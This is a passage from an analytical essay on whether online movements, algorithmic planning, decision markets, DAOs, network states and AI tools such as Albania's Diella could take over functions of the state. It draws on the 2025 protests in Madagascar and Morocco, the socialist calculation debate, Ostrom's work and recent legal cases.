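In Madagascar, a group called Gen Z Mada used social media to organise protests against power cuts and water shortages from 25 September. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government, but the protesters wanted him to leave office too. On 11 October CAPSAT, an elite army unit that had helped to bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, sided with the protesters and refused to fire on them. Rajoelina fled the country. On 14 October the National Assembly voted to remove him, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT announced that the army was taking over. The constitutional court invited Randrianirina to act as head of state, and three days later he took the oath as president.

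The protesters brought down a president in less than three weeks but did not choose his successor. Randrianirina promised elections within two years. When he appointed a businessman as prime minister, Gen Z Mada complained that he had not consulted them. Tufekci's argument applies well here, because the movement could agree that Rajoelina should leave but had no candidate ready to replace him.

In Morocco, protests began on 27 September after eight women died following caesarean sections at a public hospital in Agadir. Young people contrasted the state of the hospitals with the new stadiums for the 2030 World Cup. Their movement, GenZ 212, named after the country's telephone code, also organised on Discord. Within weeks, its server had more than 150,000 members, who debated and voted on whether to continue the protests.

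GenZ 212 worked within the existing political system by asking King Mohammed VI, its highest authority, to dismiss the government. The king kept the government in place. The security forces remained loyal, arrested many protesters and killed three people in a clash near Agadir. Later in October, the king chaired a meeting that approved a budget with 140 billion dirhams (about $15 billion) for health and education, along with plans to help young people stand for parliament. These measures may help patients in Agadir more than a new prime minister would, but they are at most an improvement to the existing system, not a replacement for it.

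| | Nepal | Madagascar | Morocco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online movement's main political demand | Karki as interim prime minister | The president's resignation | Dismissal of the government |
| Armed forces | Brokered a deal | One unit joined the protests, then took power | Stayed loyal to the king |
| Who gave the outcome its authority | The president | The army, then the constitutional court | The king, who rejected the main demand |
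| Who governed next | Karki, then an elected party | A colonel | The same government |

Three cases from one autumn cannot establish a general rule, and the countries differ in many other ways. But the size of the online group does not explain the results. Morocco's server was about as large as Nepal's, but its members never got to choose a prime minister.

### Is it too early to judge?

Supporters of online self-government can reply that these are first attempts. Nepal's protesters had a few days, used a program designed for gamers, and relied on moderators with no training for the job. England's parliament began in the thirteenth century as an assembly that kings summoned largely when they wanted money, and anyone who judged representative government by those first meetings would have been badly wrong. According to Last, the nation-state took centuries to develop, so we can learn little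 from a week on Discord about what might eventually succeed it.

Some of the faults in Nepal's online decision-making are easy to correct, so its experience doesn't show that online decisions can never work. Estonia already holds online elections in which each citizen has a secure identity and one vote, as Garimella points out, and a movement could use Polis to look for candidates acceptable to rival groups. But Estonia's digital identities come from the state, and a movement that has just brought down a government may not be able to rely on that government's registers. A better count also would not have obliged Sigdel to accept the result.

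The reply also needs some limit, or people could use it to excuse any failure for centuries. One encouraging sign would be a new government giving its online supporters a permanent, binding role in some decisions. In Nepal, the supporters' best-known organiser became a minister instead, and the government has often bypassed even the elected parliament.

England's early parliaments gained power over time because kings kept asking them for taxes. Online movements would need something that rulers want just as regularly. Nepal's protesters briefly had it, since the army was holding talks partly to prevent new protests the next day, and the crowds outside its headquarters thinned once Shah endorsed Karki. Strikes or a refusal to pay taxes could give a movement more lasting leverage, but people would have to make sacrifices for months, which is far harder than uniting behind a slogan.

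## Could data-driven tools replace markets and ministries?

Nepal's protesters changed who ran the ministries without replacing the ministries themselves. Whoever is prime minister, somebody has to decide how much fuel to import, which company repairs a bridge and how many nurses to train. In most countries ministries make some of these decisions and markets make the rest. Several writers would instead make them with software that matches offers with needs, calculates production plans or runs betting markets to choose policies. Albania has given a chatbot the title of minister.

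### Trading without money

Barter usually fails because two people rarely want exactly what the other has. In 2015 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed getting round this with an "offer network", a program that searches for longer loops of exchange. Heylighen, in *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, explains the idea with rules of the form A → B, which mean that somebody will give B on condition of receiving A. Suppose three owners in the apartment building enter these rules:

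- Anna: English lessons → painting a hall
- Boris: radiator repair → English lessons
- Carla: painting a hall → radiator repair

Anna paints halls and wants lessons, Boris gives lessons and wants a repair, and Carla does repairs and wants her hall painted. No two of them can trade with each other, so the program starts from Anna's wish for lessons and works backwards to find a loop that includes all three. The more rules people enter, the more such loops there are to find.

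Kidney exchanges provide the best evidence that this can work. Almost every country bans the sale of kidneys, and many patients have a willing relative whose kidney is incompatible. Exchange programmes use algorithms to find loops in which each donor gives to another donor's relative. They also start chains from people who donate without asking for anything in return. These exchanges lead to about a thousand transplants a year in the United States.

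But a kidney exchange swaps one kidney for one kidney, and most trades are less even. Say Anna charges €300 for a hall, Carla €200 for the repair and Boris €25 a lesson. With money, Anna can buy eight lessons and keep €100 for next year. In the loop, €100 of work goes unpaid, Anna's if Boris gives her eight lessons and Boris's if he gives her twelve. Prices also help decide who gets Carla's only free Saturday, and a rising price for repairs encourages other people to learn the trade. A matching program needs another way to do all this.

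Heylighen admits that exact matches will be very hard to find without money to make up the differences. The proposed remedy comes from small communities that live by gifts. Some people would offer things unconditionally, giving the program some leeway in matching, and a reputation system would track each person's contributions. People with a good reputation would be more likely to get what they asked for.

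Heylighen has serious reasons for wanting to do without money. For example, a person who falls ill and loses her job needs more medical care than before, but her market demand falls because she cannot pay. People can also accumulate money without limit, so the rich get richer. But a score that rises when people give, and that persuades others to give to them, is rather like money. Letting people accumulate it may bring back some of the same inequality, while preventing them from doing so would make the score worse at rewarding someone like Anna, who has given more than she received.

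The plan also needs a state, or something like one. *The offer network protocol* (2016) includes "governance through legal constraints" in its roadmap, and somebody would have to make those laws and enforce them if Carla let Anna paint her hall but never fixed the radiator. Heylighen called the offer network "little more than a promising idea", and nobody has since built one that could run a town's economy.

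### Can a computer plan an economy?

For almost a century before Goertzel's proposal, economists had been arguing about whether an economy can do without market prices. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not make sensible economic calculations. In a market economy, a government considering a railway can add up the cost of the steel, land and labour and compare the total with what the railway would save. If the state owns all the steel and land, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. The planners know how many tonnes of steel and hectares of land they need, but they cannot combine these amounts into a total cost to compare with the savings.

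The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for steel and tell factory managers to treat it as given, use the cheapest method of production, and expand until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up. People would still choose their own jobs and what to buy. Shortly before his death in 1965, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market was a kind of pre-electronic computer.

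Friedrich Hayek objected that the main difficulty was getting the numbers to put into the equations. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that much economic knowledge is local and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half-empty. No statistical office collects this. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. The price therefore passes on the useful part of what people know and gives them a reason to act on it.

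Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, revived Lange's side in the early 1990s. They start from a list of the goods people are to receive and calculate how much steel, electricity and other inputs the economy has to produce to make them. For ten million products, the textbook method takes about 3 × 10²⁰ multiplications, or ten years on a computer that does a trillion a second. But most products use only a few others directly. If each uses a hundred, a program can start with a rough answer and improve it in perhaps thirty rounds of a billion multiplications each, which takes the same computer less than a second.

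Under Cockshott and Cottrell's proposal, people would earn credits for hours worked and spend them on consumer goods. Planners would make more of whatever sold for more credits than the hours of labour it took to make. This answers part of Hayek's objection, because shoppers still reveal what they want. It does less to answer his point about local knowledge, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half-empty.

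The statistician Cosma Shalizi re-examined the arithmetic in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). Shalizi's planner has a harder job than Cockshott and Cottrell's because it must find the best of all possible plans. With standard methods, the work grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could handle the Soviet economy's 12 million or so products in one second. But the same product at a different place or time needs its own variable, since bread in Moscow today is no use to somebody in Vladivostok next month. If this multiplies the number of variables by a thousand, the work grows by 1,000³·⁵, or about 30 billion, and the computer needs about a thousand years instead of one second.

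This objection is weaker than it looks, because the formula describes difficult cases, computers and algorithms keep improving, and a planner could settle for a good plan instead of the best one. Markets do not find the best plan either. Shalizi also objects that, to call one plan better than another, the planner needs to know how many hospital beds are worth giving up for a new railway. People disagree about that, however powerful their computers are. They could vote, but hardly anybody can compare two plans that each contain billions of numbers. Shalizi would rather have markets and democratic politics keep each other in check than rely on markets alone.

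### What Chile's computers did

Supporters of planning often point to Project Cybersyn, which the British management consultant Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. The government had nationalised many companies and wanted to know what was happening in them. Factories sent figures on production, supplies and absent workers to Santiago by telex, a network of connected typewriters. A program there looked for unusual changes and was meant to warn the factory first, so that its managers could fix the problem before their superiors heard about it.

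The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to weaken the government. Officials used it to find shortages and direct the trucks that were still running. The historian Eden Medina reports that by May 1973 the system covered, at least to some degree, about a quarter of the nationalised companies, and that this quarter earned half of the sector's revenue.

Cybersyn helped Chile's ministries communicate faster, but it did not plan the economy, and the ministries kept their powers. It set no prices and did not calculate what each factory should make. Much of the data arrived too late to be useful. The famous control room was a prototype from which nobody ever managed the economy, and a program for simulating the whole economy also remained experimental. The project ended after the army overthrew Allende in September 1973, so nobody can say how it would have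 developed.

### Does AI change the argument?

AI weakens Hayek's argument in one respect. A planner can now collect information from sensors, delivery records and customers' messages that no statistical office could have handled in 1945, and a language model can interpret much of it. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can make local knowledge usable by people far away, which favours more centralised decisions. But they mainly discuss companies, and a retailer that plans its deliveries centrally still buys trucks at market prices and can go bankrupt if it plans badly.

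Other economists think AI does not solve the main problem. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argued in 2020 that the data depend on people's incentives, which a planner would change. If a factory's target depends on the capacity its manager reports, he has reason to understate it, and a program trained on his reports will underestimate what the factory can produce. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argued in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023) that part of the knowledge planners need does not exist until entrepreneurs compete, try things and lose money. For example, no record can show how many people would buy a product that nobody has yet offered them.

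This second argument is the stronger of the two, but it applies less to familiar goods. An AI planner might do quite well at supplying electricity, bread and school meals, where demand changes slowly, but badly at deciding which new medicines to develop. It would also have to do better than companies that use the same AI. Faster computers help with the calculations, but they do not make managers honest or determine how much a hospital bed is worth.

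### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would leave the choice of goals to voters and give most of the remaining decisions to betting markets. Under this system, which he calls futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which could include income, health, leisure and whatever else they cared about. When somebody proposed a policy, people would bet on how high welfare would be with and without it. If bettors clearly expected the policy to raise welfare, it would become law. Parliament would remain, but only to define and measure welfare, and ministries would lose much of their say over policy.

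Rodriguez and Watkins favour such decision markets mainly because they expect the chance of profit to attract well-informed people and the risk of loss to deter others. They add that virtual money backed by prizes or reputation can also work. Using virtual money would keep the rich from having more influence.

Their support for this is a simulation in which each citizen knows different amounts about different subjects. With no incentives, everybody takes part and contributes on a random subject. With incentives, people contribute on the subject they know best, and the less they know about it, the likelier they are to stay out. In a small example with three citizens and three subjects, the group ends up 0.54 away from the truth without incentives and 0.34 away with them. (The article prints 0.287 and 0.113, because it leaves out the square root in its own formula.)

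Incentives also do better in the larger simulation, with 1,000 citizens and 50 subjects, but the program's assumptions make that result almost inevitable. The program contains no prices or trades. It assumes that incentives make people stick to what they know, whereas real markets also attract people who are confident but wrong.

### When the higher price misleads

Suppose the owners of the building choose the average resale price of a flat in two years as their measure of success. They are considering a lift, so they open two markets. In the first, a contract pays one euro for every €1,000 of that price if they install the lift. If they do not, the organisers cancel all trades and refund the money. The second market works the same way for the case without a lift. The contracts trade at €214 with the lift and €184 without it, so traders expect average prices of €214,000 and €184,000. This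 suggests that the owners should install the lift.

But the traders also know there is a 50% chance that the city will build a metro station next door. The table shows what a flat would be worth in each case, in thousands of euros.

| | Station | No station |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 218 | 178 |
| No lift | 220 | 180 |

The lift makes every flat worth €2,000 less, perhaps because it is expensive to maintain. The owners will hear about the station before they make their final decision, though, and good news will put them in the mood to spend. Traders think the owners will install the lift with 90% probability if the station comes and 10% if it does not. A lift is then a sign of a station:

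- Price with the lift: 0.9 × 218 + 0.1 × 178 = 214
- Price without the lift: 0.1 × 220 + 0.9 × 180 = 184

Both prices are accurate forecasts of what flats will be worth if the owners turn out to install a lift, but the owners need to know how much a lift would change the value of their flats.

Making the decision automatically from the prices, before anyone hears about the station, solves the problem in this example. The prices become 198 and 200, and the owners rightly reject the lift. This does not always work. A trader who bids early on the lift gets her money back unless later traders favour it, so she can afford to bid more than she thinks it is worth today. The blogger Dynomight made this kind of objection in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025). Hanson replied that the flaw is minor and that organisations can correct for it, for instance by settling a small share of decisions at random.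 That may be acceptable for a lift, but voters would probably object if a government decided on a hospital closure that way.

Somebody can also rig the comparison. A large investor might announce that he will sell everything if his proposal fails, which lowers the price under "fail" without making the proposal better. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several attacks in which a proposal wins without creating the value that its price suggests. Its remedies require human reviewers to decide what the market may consider, so the system would still need the kind of committee it was supposed to remove. Those reviewers could let their own bad proposals through and block other people's.

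### How decision markets have fared

No national government works this way, so the evidence comes mainly from blockchain organisations. The best-known example is MetaDAO, which runs decision markets for itself and for other projects on the Solana blockchain. For each proposal, traders buy and sell the organisation's token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market. The program compares the average prices over a few days and approves the proposal if the pass price is higher by a set margin, usually 3%. Unlike in token voting, other traders can profit at the expense of a rich trader who pushes the price the wrong way.

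One of MetaDAO's own decisions shows the system at its best. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that the team proposed selling about 1.47 million new tokens to two investment firms for $6 million. This was 30 to 40% below the market price. The team wanted the money to hire people and operate for longer, but the market rejected the deal. Existing holders would have paid for the discount, so the token's price was a good way to judge the proposal.

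In June 2026, holders of the ZKFG token used MetaDAO to approve a buyout that exchanged their tokens for digital dollars and closed the organisation. The trade site Solana Compass gives the final prices as $0.1614 under "pass" and $0.1545 under "fail", a gap of about 4.5%, with $647,450 traded over three days. Traders again had a fairly easy job, because they only had to judge whether the offer was worth more than the token would be without it.

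Most political questions are harder to express as a price. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* observes that decision markets seem useful only for choices big enough to move the token's price, which a change of mascot is not. Many of a ministry's decisions are similarly small. A second morning bus matters a good deal to the people of a village, but it would not visibly change any measure of national welfare.

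Use of the system has grown from a small base. The same article counted at least a dozen teams that had joined MetaDAO, and pineanalytics's *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counted six token launches through it in that quarter, up from one in each earlier quarter. All decisions officially go through the markets, but MetaDAO also has its own committee. Blockworks notes that six people hold keys to certain controls, and any three can remove or cancel a proposal. They are supposed to step in when a proposal or team cannot otherwise carry out a decision.

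These cases show that a decision market can run an organisation's finances, but it is much harder to tell whether it runs them well. When the market rejects a proposal, the organisers cancel the bets that assumed it would pass, and nobody finds out what would have happened if it had. MetaDAO, for example, might be richer today if it had taken the $6 million.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's experiment is much simpler in design. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and make the bidding for government contracts "100% incorruptible". Diella had started as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. The state's information technology agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

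Using a program to award public contracts is appealing because it has no relatives to favour, but the people who choose its data and instructions may. In September 2026, a year after Diella's promotion, the agency that developed it was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

Diella was never legally a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The president's decree did not list Diella among the ministers, and made Rama responsible for its "establishment and functioning". A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella made any real decisions. The government had not explained what data Diella used or who supervised it.

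Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees concerning Diella. The court rejected their request in October 2026, but held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that, in the court's view, the decrees had not created a new ministry. Rama kept his virtual minister because the court considered that Diella had no powers of its own.

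Diella does not seem to have awarded any contracts either. In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was still announcing that public procurement would start using AI that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. In a speech on 17 November, Rama promised a second assistant, Gjoni, to work on tenders alongside Diella. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes him as saying that companies that lost a tender would be able to check the process by hand, page by page, and that people would still make the decisions.

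That is a sensible way to use AI in procurement, and it may well reduce corruption if losing bidders can check everything. It is also far more modest than what Rama promised in 2025. An official will still sign the contract, and a company that feels cheated can complain about that official.

The actress Anila Bisha went to court to stop the government from using her face and voice for the avatar, and to claim €1 million in damages. She had to work out whom to hold responsible, and DW lists the defendants as the Council of Ministers, the state's information technology agency, a private company that helped produce the avatar, and Rama.

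## Which functions of a state can an online community take over?

Anila Bisha could take her complaint to a court. A community that wanted to manage without a state would have to provide its own court, people to enforce the judgments, money to pay them, and a list of who has to obey, and voting software does little to help with any of these.

### Why people stay out of a good deal

States usually pay for public goods such as street lamps out of taxes. People who hope that online networks could provide these goods without taxes can appeal to the Coase theorem, which other economists drew from a 1960 article by Ronald Coase. It holds that people will reach an efficient result, one that wastes no possible gain, if bargaining and enforcement cost them nothing. If the internet makes bargaining almost free, perhaps neighbours could agree to buy their own lamps.

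Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that this leaves out a step. If an agreement is really voluntary, people first decide whether to take part in the bargaining, and only those who choose to take part then bargain.

Suppose lighting costs €50 a month and would give each of ten households €8 a month of benefit. If all ten share the cost, each pays €5 and gains €3. But a household that doesn't join while the other nine pay gains the full €8. Members would still gain more by leaving when there are nine or eight of them. With seven, each pays about €7.14 and gains €0.86, and would lose that gain by leaving, because the other six would get only €48 of benefit in total and would not buy the lighting.

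A group of exactly seven can therefore be stable while the other three neighbours use the light for free, but every household would rather be one of the three. If each household decides separately and all are equally likely to join, joining is as attractive as staying out only when the probability of joining is about 23%. At that probability, at least seven households join about once in 500 attempts.

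Dixit and Olson likewise find outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and show that even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient outcome. In the example, a meeting that takes up a euro's worth of each member's time would upset it, because each member of the group of seven gains less than a euro. Coercion can restore efficiency. If all ten households had to pay €5 each, they would all be better off than with no light.

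In a laboratory test, *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) found that groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, especially in larger groups. Letting people talk before they decided whether to join made little difference.

Even if an online community can exclude outsiders, unlike the provider of a street lamp, some people may still refuse to contribute, as Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) show in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*. Two families have houses on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, so each gains 8 if they split the cost. A cheap cable costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Suppose one family refuses to contribute, knowing that the other will be glad to sell it access later for half of what access is worth. The family that buys the cable gains 24 − 32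 + 12 = 4 from the good one and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the cheap one, so it buys the cheap one. The holdout then gains 10 instead of 8. This result assumes that the holdout can ignore all offers until the cable is in place, without first making an offer itself, and Ellingsen and Paltseva call that assumption debatable.

### What changes with size

*Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups that succeed only if enough members contribute, and whose members know their own costs but not each other's. As such a group grows, success becomes almost certain if the number of contributors needed grows more slowly than the group's size to the power of two-thirds, and almost impossible if that number grows faster. For a group that becomes 1,000 times larger, the dividing line is a 100-fold increase in the number of contributors needed.

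Volunteers have done so well with knowledge partly because an encyclopedia with 1,000 times more readers does not need 100 times more editors. They are less suited to running a health service or an army that needs a contribution from a fixed share of the population.

An organisation that can only ask for help can still find out who is willing and, if enough people volunteer, pick exactly as many as it needs, so that nobody's effort is wasted. Battaglini and Palfrey think this can work for groups of thousands, but that societies of tens of millions need a government with coercive powers. They explain the difference with an event that needs three of ten neighbours for an afternoon and is worth 0.5 to each of the ten. Nobody's afternoon is worth more than 1, so if the three are drawn at random, each neighbour gives up at most 0.3 on average for a benefit of 0.5, and all of them have reason to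 agree to the draw beforehand. But someone whose afternoon is worth 0.8 has no reason to turn up once she is drawn, and a voluntary organisation, unlike a government, can't make her.

The model leaves out duty and the pleasure of taking part, which evidently help motivate people who give blood or write free software. Those motives seem less likely to lead people to fund a country's pensions every month.

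### Communities that govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying fishers, herders and farmers who had solved problems like these without a government telling them how. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, she describes a comparison of farmer-run and state-run irrigation systems in Nepal. The farmers' systems tended to produce more rice, share water more fairly and stay in better repair, and a larger database of 229 systems confirmed their advantage.

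Ostrom and her colleagues also tested self-government in the laboratory. People in groups of eight could each put tokens into a shared resource that paid less as they overused it. Theory predicted that each group would put in a total of 64 tokens, although 36 would have earned them considerably more. Groups that could not communicate did even worse than predicted. Groups that met face to face did much better, and those that talked and then adopted their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum.

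Talking helped in Ostrom's experiment but hardly at all in the 2016 one, perhaps because Ostrom's participants were already in the group and had to decide how to behave in it, while the 2016 participants had to decide whether to join.

Ostrom found no single set of rules that worked everywhere, but communities that lasted tended to share these features:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
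- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The users, or monitors who answer to them, watch both the resource and one another.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
- Quarrels can go to a quick, cheap local forum.
- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several layers.

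A later review of over 100 studies found that about two-thirds of them supported the list. Online groups can easily meet several of these conditions, because a server records who did what and moderators can move from a warning to a short suspension to a ban. But a banned user can often come back under another name, whereas a farmer cannot escape a penalty by moving his field.

The most important condition here is that the government accepts a group's right to govern itself. Ostrom's farmers managed their water well inside a state that accepted this right. Organising in layers, as a federation of small groups, partly solves the problem of size because it avoids asking millions of strangers to volunteer for one project. But if a village upstream takes all the water and ignores the federation, somebody needs the power to stop it.

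### When a DAO goes to court

DAOs have tried to remove the need for someone to carry out their rules by writing them into programs that run automatically. In August 2021, for example, a company called bZeroX transferred control of its platform for betting on digital currency prices to the holders of its tokens, who became Ooki DAO. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) alleged that the founders had expected the transfer to put the platform beyond the reach of American law. It sued the DAO itself, and nobody appeared in court to defend it.

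In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), Judge William Orrick treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, roughly a group of people who pursue a common purpose without forming a company. This made it a "person" that the regulator could sue. The judge had jurisdiction because token holders had voted and the founders had acted for the DAO from within the United States.

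The judge imposed a penalty of $643,542, permanently banned the DAO from trading, and ordered web hosts and domain registrars to take down its site, according to the CFTC (2023). In a separate order, the CFTC held the founders liable for debts arising from the DAO's violations, partly because they were members. Nobody contested the facts, so the judge accepted the CFTC's account as true, and the case settles less than a full trial would have. But it shows that a judge in San Francisco who cannot easily stop a DAO's program running on thousands of computers can still order an American company to remove the website through which most customers find it, and order a founder to pay.

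Many DAOs have since looked for protection in state law. Wyoming's governor signed a law in March 2024 that lets them register as "decentralized unincorporated nonprofit associations", as Cieplak, Wink and colleagues report. Alabama followed with a law due to take effect in October 2026. According to The Block's *Alabama governor signs bill creating legal framework for DAO-like nonprofit entities*, an association needs at least 100 members and may earn profits but not distribute them. In return, members are generally not personally liable for what it does. a16z crypto's *The missing legal layer for DAOs* adds West Virginia to the states with such a law and names Uniswap's governance body and Nouns DAO among the adopters. The investment firm has an interest in the law's success, but its list of adopters suggests that large DAOs want the legal protection states can offer.

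Limited liability binds people who never joined the DAO, such as a creditor who wants to collect from its members, so token holders could not create it by voting. The legislature that grants the protection can also change its terms. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments* summarises changes that took effect in July 2026, little more than two years after the original law.

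Private courts on a blockchain have similar limits. Kleros, the best known, draws jurors at random from people who have put down a deposit, and rewards those who vote with the majority. If the two sides have locked money into a program beforehand, the program pays the winner. This can settle a dispute about a website design quickly and cheaply, but it is less useful against a tenant who owes more than his deposit or refuses to move out. In Mexico, an arbitrator used a Kleros jury to decide a dispute over a lease, and the landlord then had to ask an ordinary court to enforce the award.

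Defence is even harder for an online community to take over. In 2022 people around the world gave more than $100 million in cryptocurrency to support Ukraine against Russia's invasion. The money helped because Ukraine already had a state and an army that could use it.

### Proving that each member is one person

A community that wants one vote per person has to know whether "Ghost" and "Jalebi" are two different people, while a DAO that counts tokens does not. The community has three main ways to find out.

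| Method | Who confirms a member's identity | Whom it tends to exclude | How people can cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ID | A government register | Stateless people, or anyone the government rejects | Officials can issue false papers |
| Biometrics | Whoever runs the scanners | People who distrust the operator or live far from a scanner | People can sell their accounts after a scan |
| Vouching | Existing members | Newcomers with no friends inside | A clique can vouch for invented people |

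State ID is the most practical choice for a large vote, because governments have already done the expensive work of checking births, deaths and addresses. Cryptography can let a voter prove that she holds a valid passport, and has not voted yet, without showing which passport it is. The community still depends on the government to issue the passports.

Verifying identity with biometrics replaces the government with another authority. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, photographs people's irises with a metal sphere and allows each iris one account. Kenya suspended its registrations in 2023, and Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data there in 2024. A community that relied on World would depend on a company and on the regulators of every country where it operates. Buyers have also paid people to register and hand over their accounts,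 which even a perfect scanner would not prevent.

Having members vouch for new members fits the idea of a self-governing network best. But if each member may vouch for five others, one dishonest member can create five false accounts, which can vouch for 25 more, which can vouch for another 125. Designers respond by requiring several sponsors for each new account, or by looking for clusters of accounts with few links to the rest of the network. The second method can also flag a real village whose inhabitants mostly know one another, because their accounts form a similar cluster.

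None of these methods determines who ought to be a member. States mostly assign membership by birth, which is arbitrary but keeps people with opposing interests together. In the 2018 essay *Citizenship in the Era of Blockchain-Based Virtual Nations*, De Filippi sees a danger in communities that people join and leave at will. Members who disagree can leave instead of compromising, which taken to an extreme would mean "the end of politics". De Filippi also discusses the political theorist Rainer Bauböck's concern about redistribution. A health fund in which the healthy pay for the sick, for example, lasts only if the healthy stay.

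De Filippi answers that the compromises would move to a different level, because communities would still have to bargain with one another. This may be true, but a community of sick people would have little to bargain with.

### Network states and network nations

Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has the most ambitious plan for turning an online group into a country. In *The Network State* (2022), he proposes that a community form online around a shared purpose, learn to act together, and meet in person. It would then raise money for land and buildings in several places, connect them over the internet, and publish a running count of its members, income and property. Eventually it would become impressive enough for existing states to recognise it.

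The last step, diplomatic recognition, is up to existing states. An online community with a chain of co-living houses would have a weaker case for it than Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia in 1991 and has had its own territory, army and currency for decades. No member of the United Nations recognised Somaliland until Israel did in December 2025.

In *Network Nations*, De Filippi and Beer object that Srinivasan's plan largely recreates the old kind of sovereignty and adds the logic of a technology start-up. They propose a community that shares an identity and governs its own affairs across borders without claiming land. It would seek "functional sovereignty", the freedom to run a particular service such as housing, digital infrastructure or a solidarity fund with little outside interference. Members could belong to several such nations and keep their passports. Members would earn influence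 through work for the community, recorded in credentials that nobody can sell.

This avoids rule by the wealthiest members, but somebody has to judge whose work counts. Calzada (2026) warns in *The illusion of the Web3 decentralization* that both models may shift power to people with technical skill. De Filippi and Beer, however, state clearly that network nations should complement states, not replace them, so by their account success would mean bypassing the state in some areas.

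### Bitnation and Próspera

Bitnation, founded in 2014, called itself a borderless voluntary nation. It offered identity documents, notary services, property and company registration, and dispute resolution on a blockchain. De Filippi described it in 2018 as a project intended to replace the nation-state. No state recognised it, and it seems to have faded away within a few years.

Bitnation's problem was probably less its software than that its documents had little use. A register of house ownership is valuable because a court will evict someone who is not on it, and Bitnation had no court to enforce its records. In the same period, Estonia was offering foreigners a digital identity, backed by its legal system, with which they can run an Estonian company from abroad. Estonia had about 28,000 "e-residents" when De Filippi wrote, and Calzada puts the number at more than 100,000, mostly entrepreneurs.

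Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, also had a legal system behind it for a while. It is a private company's development, not an online community, but admirers of Srinivasan's idea have held long gatherings there, and it comes closer than most projects to a start-up with its own laws. A 2013 Honduran law let investors create zones with their own taxes, business regulations and civil courts, though Honduran criminal law still applied.

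In April 2022, under a new president, the Honduran congress repealed the law. Próspera's parent company responded by filing a claim at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes for up to $10.8 billion, about a third of the country's annual economic output. The company argued that Honduras had guaranteed the zone's legal status for 50 years. In September 2024, the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. In February 2025, the arbitrators rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first, which allowed the claim to proceed. The party that had created the zones won back the presidency at the end of 2025, which may make a settlement easier.

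Próspera has kept operating even though the Honduran congress voted to repeal the single law that gave it its powers. The repeal caused its legal troubles, and its best remaining recourse is a tribunal that exists because states signed a treaty. Even if the company wins, it will receive money from Honduran taxpayers, and the arbitrators cannot make Roatán a separate country.

### Who can switch off the network?

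De Filippi and Beer write that in a network society "infrastructure is territory". If so, outside powers control much of the territory that online communities depend on. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, more than in any earlier year. Myanmar had 85 of them and India 84. The count is a rough measure, because a block on one messaging service counts much the same as a blackout of a whole region, but it does show how routinely authorities cut off access.

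Banning online networks can backfire on a government, as when Nepal's ban on social media led to street protests. Networks can also outlast government opposition. When China cracked down on Bitcoin mining in 2021, the network lost about half of its computing power but regained it within months, as miners set up in other countries. The ledger stayed intact, but the crackdown still hurt miners in China who had to send their machines abroad.

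De Filippi and Beer would like communities to own more of their equipment, such as data centres, radio relays that pass messages from house to house, and small power grids. This would make a shutdown harder, but the equipment would have a physical location, and whoever controls the police there could confiscate it.

### Losing functions one at a time

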